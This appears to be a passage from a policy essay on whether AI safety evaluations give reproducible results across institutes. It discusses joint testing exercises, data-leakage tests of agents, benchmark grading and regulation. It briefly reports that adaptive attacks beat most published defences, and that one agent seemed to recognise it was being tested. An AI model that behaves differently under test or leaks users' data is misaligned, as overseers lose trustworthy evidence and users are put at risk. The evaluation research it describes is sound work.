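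The other half measured hacking skill. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), the AI Office was one of three members that ran these tests. The others were Britain and Australia. To ensure that their setups matched, they first ran a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a fixed set of tools. Each institute then varied different settings.

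That baseline could have given the network its first proper reproducibility figures, but Seah and colleagues pool the results instead of listing them by laboratory. They found that the choice of task set mattered most, while changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect. Higher temperatures clearly worsened the performance of the model they call Model E, though they name the other model by mistake in their summary of key findings.

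The institutes also found faults in the test itself. The instructions for one task gave the name of a file the agent had to open as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The researchers discovered the error by reading the agents' records. Comparing results between laboratories would not have revealed it, because every laboratory using the task would have had the same problem.

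### The same scenarios in Singapore and Korea

The best comparison between laboratories so far involved only two, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The Singapore institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the exercise, which the two announced in January 2026. The institutes tested whether agents leak private data during ordinary office work, such as handling a refund or setting up accounts for a new employee.

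Both institutes ran the same 11 scenarios ten times on each of three models. They agreed on the core tasks and the main settings, but each used its own servers, prompts and surrounding software. They had written 5 to 15 yes-or-no conditions for each scenario, such as whether the agent had disclosed a password in an email. A run counted as fully safe only if it met every safety condition that applied.

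| Model | Fully safe runs, Singapore | Fully safe runs, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Safety conditions met, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 35% | 84% | 79% |
| B | 36% | 14% | 70% | 60% |
| C | 14% | 3% | 64% | 60% |

Both laboratories ranked the models in the same order, but their scores were far apart. A regulator who required at least half of all runs to be fully safe would pass Model A in Singapore and fail it in Korea. Model B's score in Singapore was slightly higher than Model A's in Korea, so a buyer comparing a certificate from each laboratory could choose the wrong model.

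The institutes attributed the gap to differences in their setups and in the software around the agents. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap for Model A, because 22 points is more than three times the standard error for about 110 runs at each laboratory. The grader's error rate does not obviously explain it either. People disagreed with the automated safety grades 18% of the time in both countries, although the errors could have gone in different directions.

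All-or-nothing scoring made the gap look larger. Suppose a run has ten independent safety conditions. If an agent meets each one 95% of the time, about 60% of its runs will be fully safe. If it meets each one 90% of the time, the figure falls to about 35%. This scoring rule may be right for passwords, since one leak is enough to do damage, but it magnifies small differences between laboratories.

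Counting conditions separately has its own weakness. An agent that fails to send an email cannot leak anything in it, so the institutes left out conditions that the agent had not got far enough to trigger. This removed 82% of the conditions for Model C in Korea. The institutes also excluded runs that exceeded a step limit, including 41 of Korea's 110 runs for the same model. The 60% in the table is therefore based on only 47 conditions, and is weak evidence of how safe Model C would be if it were more capable.

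### What a precision study would add

The table lists the occasions on which more than one institute ran the same test.

| Exercise | Who ran it | What it measured | Results by laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Mathematics and reading | Published |
| February 2025 | Singapore, with Japan and Australia for one language each | Harmful answers | Not compared in the main findings |
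| July 2025 | Britain, European Union, Australia | Hacking skill | Pooled |
| January 2026 | Singapore, Korea | Data leaks by agents | Published |

ISO's method calls for at least eight laboratories, but no exercise had more than three running the same test. The institutes were also volunteers with unusual expertise, so an ordinary testing company might do worse.

The institutes' stated aim was to improve their methods, so it would be unfair to judge the exercises as precision studies. None of them produced separate figures for repeatability and reproducibility, which a regulator would need to set a guard band. The network could get those figures for a harmful-output test by writing down the full setup, sending it to eight or more laboratories and forbidding them to consult each other. Each laboratory would run the test several times on the same public weights and publish every result, including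 outliers. The laboratories could also grade each other's saved answers, to separate differences between graders from differences in how the models ran.

This would be much cheaper than crashing cars, but it would work best for models whose weights are public. For other models, the laboratories depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) discussed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get access to test new models from the two companies. If even one leading institute cannot test a model, a round robin on it is not possible.

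The network has moved from joint tests towards written advice. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, its members confirmed a new mandate and a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. The network completed its first agreed guidance around the time of a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that agents will get particular attention next.

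NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to state what they want to measure, record every change to their procedure and check automated grades against human ones. Most of this would be familiar to an accredited laboratory. But the guidance mainly covers tests of what a model can do, and excludes attempts to break its safeguards, even simple tests of whether it refuses. It also does not cover how to interpret results. Its general advice can be applied to measuring an attack success rate, but it provides no agreed procedure for that test.

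### What the written rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to making reproducibility mandatory. Developers can voluntarily sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to NAAIMES, an appendix on safety and security requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (the test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility.

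The code sets no numerical limit on how much two results may differ. Singapore and Korea could both claim that their results are reproducible because they ranked three models in the same order, while a critic could point to the 22-point gap. The American car safety agency set tolerances of about 10% for its dummies, but nobody has yet set one for harmful answers.

The American standards agency NIST has so far offered guidance. It asked for comments until 31 March 2026 on its draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations. NIST described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge", and said it wanted to encourage their voluntary adoption. NAAIMES based its own guidance on the draft, so evaluators who follow either document are likely to adopt similar practices.

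A separate NIST publication aims to make benchmark results more statistically sound, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. The publication discusses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how much of the variation in a score comes from the questions and how much from other sources. ExecutiveGov reports that most evaluators use simpler methods, but that these models can measure uncertainty more precisely if the analyst specifies them correctly.

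The approach resembles the calculation in a round-robin study. An analyst could add the laboratory as another source of variation and estimate its effect, but would still need results from many laboratories.

In the United States, binding rules have come mainly from the states and cover how companies manage risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027, according to The Paypers (November 2026). A third law, in Illinois, will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026).

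**Numerical limits.** The EU code leaves developers to define the levels of risk they will accept, and NIST's guidance is not binding. California's law sets numerical thresholds, such as the revenue above which its strictest duties apply and the number of deaths or injuries that makes a risk catastrophic, but it does not limit how often a model may answer harmful requests. Published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws describe duties to publish, report or undergo audits, but mention no such limit. A model could therefore have an attack success rate of 60% without breaking a numerical rule in any of these documents, though a very high rate might be evidence that a company had ignored its own framework.

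### A benchmark with reference models

MLCommons has gone further than these lawmakers in grading models on their harmful answers. The first full version of its AILuminate benchmark covers 12 kinds of hazard, and MLCommons keeps the prompts for its official tests secret so that developers cannot train on them. Several automated graders together decide which answers break the benchmark's rules.

Most of its grades compare a model with a *reference system*, a benchmark result based on existing models that performed well. A model is "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many rule-breaking answers as the reference, and "Poor" if it gives more than three times as many. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed limit: fewer than 0.1% of answers may break the rules.

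A reference model works somewhat like a calibration weight. Suppose the reference gives violating answers to 4% of an old set of prompts and 6% of a harder new set. A model that gives violating answers to 3% of the old set and 4.5% of the new one has three-quarters of the reference's rate both times, so its grade would not change. The ratio would also stay the same if the grader wrongly passed half of each model's violating answers.

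A reference model could not correct for every change in a test. Zhou and colleagues found that translating requests into Chinese made one model look less safe and another look safer, so no single reference could correct for both. The reference also has to stay the same. This is easier than keeping an old crash-test dummy's pelvis in production, provided that someone stores the model's weights and software.

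The fixed limit for "Excellent" requires much more accurate graders. The limit is 0.1%, or 12 of 12,000 answers. If the graders wrongly flagged 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would appear to have about 120 violations. People would have to check the flagged answers before a regulator could use such a limit to fine anyone.

### Who would check the testers?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI work, but it does not show that a laboratory can measure an attack success rate. The natural model for accrediting that ability is ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used to accredit laboratories that test toys and calibrate breathalysers.

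The standard is general enough to cover software, but an accreditation body would need something specific to assess. A breathalyser laboratory's scope of accreditation lists a procedure, a range and an uncertainty. An AI laboratory's scope might list one version of a test, the kinds of model the laboratory can run and an uncertainty of, say, 3 points. The joint exercises have not produced evidence to support such a figure for harmful output, and NAAIMES has not yet agreed a procedure that an assessor could watch laboratory staff carry out.

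Grading would be the easiest part of testing to accredit first. An organiser could send laboratories the same saved answers, which experts had already classified, and score how many each laboratory classified correctly. This standard kind of proficiency test could reveal a bad grader without access to the model, but the organiser would first have to get experts from different countries to agree on borderline answers.

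Accreditation would also require deciding what to keep secret. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's ISED, sets out principles for reporting results so that others can interpret and compare them. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian institute favours as much transparency as possible but would let evaluators withhold dangerous material and details of successful attacks. That is sensible for a public report, but a developer facing a fine would need to see the prompts and answers, just as drivers in Massachusetts needed the failed calibration records. A regulator could disclose them to the developer under a confidentiality order, then replace those prompts before the next test.

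### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

People working on common tests believe that harmful-output results can be made comparable. NAAIMES says evaluators comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It is more flexible about prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may get poor results from another. MLCommons adds secret prompts and reference models. Neither has argued for fining companies based on the results, but a regulator that wanted to would need much of what they are building.

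In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue against relying on a fixed set of attacks. They studied 12 defences against attacks on language models, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates close to zero. When the researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and worked hard to improve them, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The earlier results might have been reproducible, but they gave little idea of how the defences would perform against a determined attacker.

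This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that a laboratory test is unrealistic, because a person attacking a model can study it and look for its weak point, whereas a wet road doesn't adapt to a truck's brakes. A developer can also train a model to resist known attacks while leaving it vulnerable to others. Agents may add to the problem by behaving differently under test. In the English tasks alone, Seah and colleagues noted at least seven instances in which one of their two agents seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation.

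A fixed test can still provide good evidence of failure. If a published attack works on a model, the model is unsafe against that attack, however well it might resist new ones. To impose a fine, a regulator has to prove that a model failed, not that every model that passes is safe. The danger is that companies and customers will treat a pass as proof of safety.

A regulator could also fix the attacker's resources instead of the attacks themselves. The rule might specify an attack program, the number of attempts and the computing time, and let the program adapt to each model. Laboratories using the same program could then compare results. If the regulator let skilled people attack the model instead, the test would be more realistic, but the score would depend heavily on who they were. The EU faced a similar choice in testing vacuum cleaners, where adding dust made the test more realistic but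 its results less reproducible.

In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues recommend that regulators first require developers to follow broad safety principles and closely supervise how they manage risk. They accept that specific rules, such as a required test procedure, are more certain and easier to enforce, but argue that such rules can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to tick boxes, especially while the risks are changing and safety methods are new. They expect the law to become more specific over time, so their disagreement with supporters of common tests is partly about timing.

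Breaches of duties of this kind can be easy to prove, because showing that a company failed to publish its framework or reported an incident late does not require measuring an attack success rate. BMW's penalty over the MINI Cooper was likewise for reporting and recall failures. It is harder to prove that a framework was inadequate or that a company did not follow it carefully enough. The carmakers won in 1972 partly because the agency had left too much to its own engineers' judgment, and an AI developer could make a similar complaint about an auditor's judgment.

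Process rules still require measurement. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to add safeguards if more than 5% of attacks succeed. The developer's own laboratory measures 4%, and an auditor measures 7%. To decide whether the developer broke its promise, the regulator would have to know how much results from two competent laboratories normally differ on that test.
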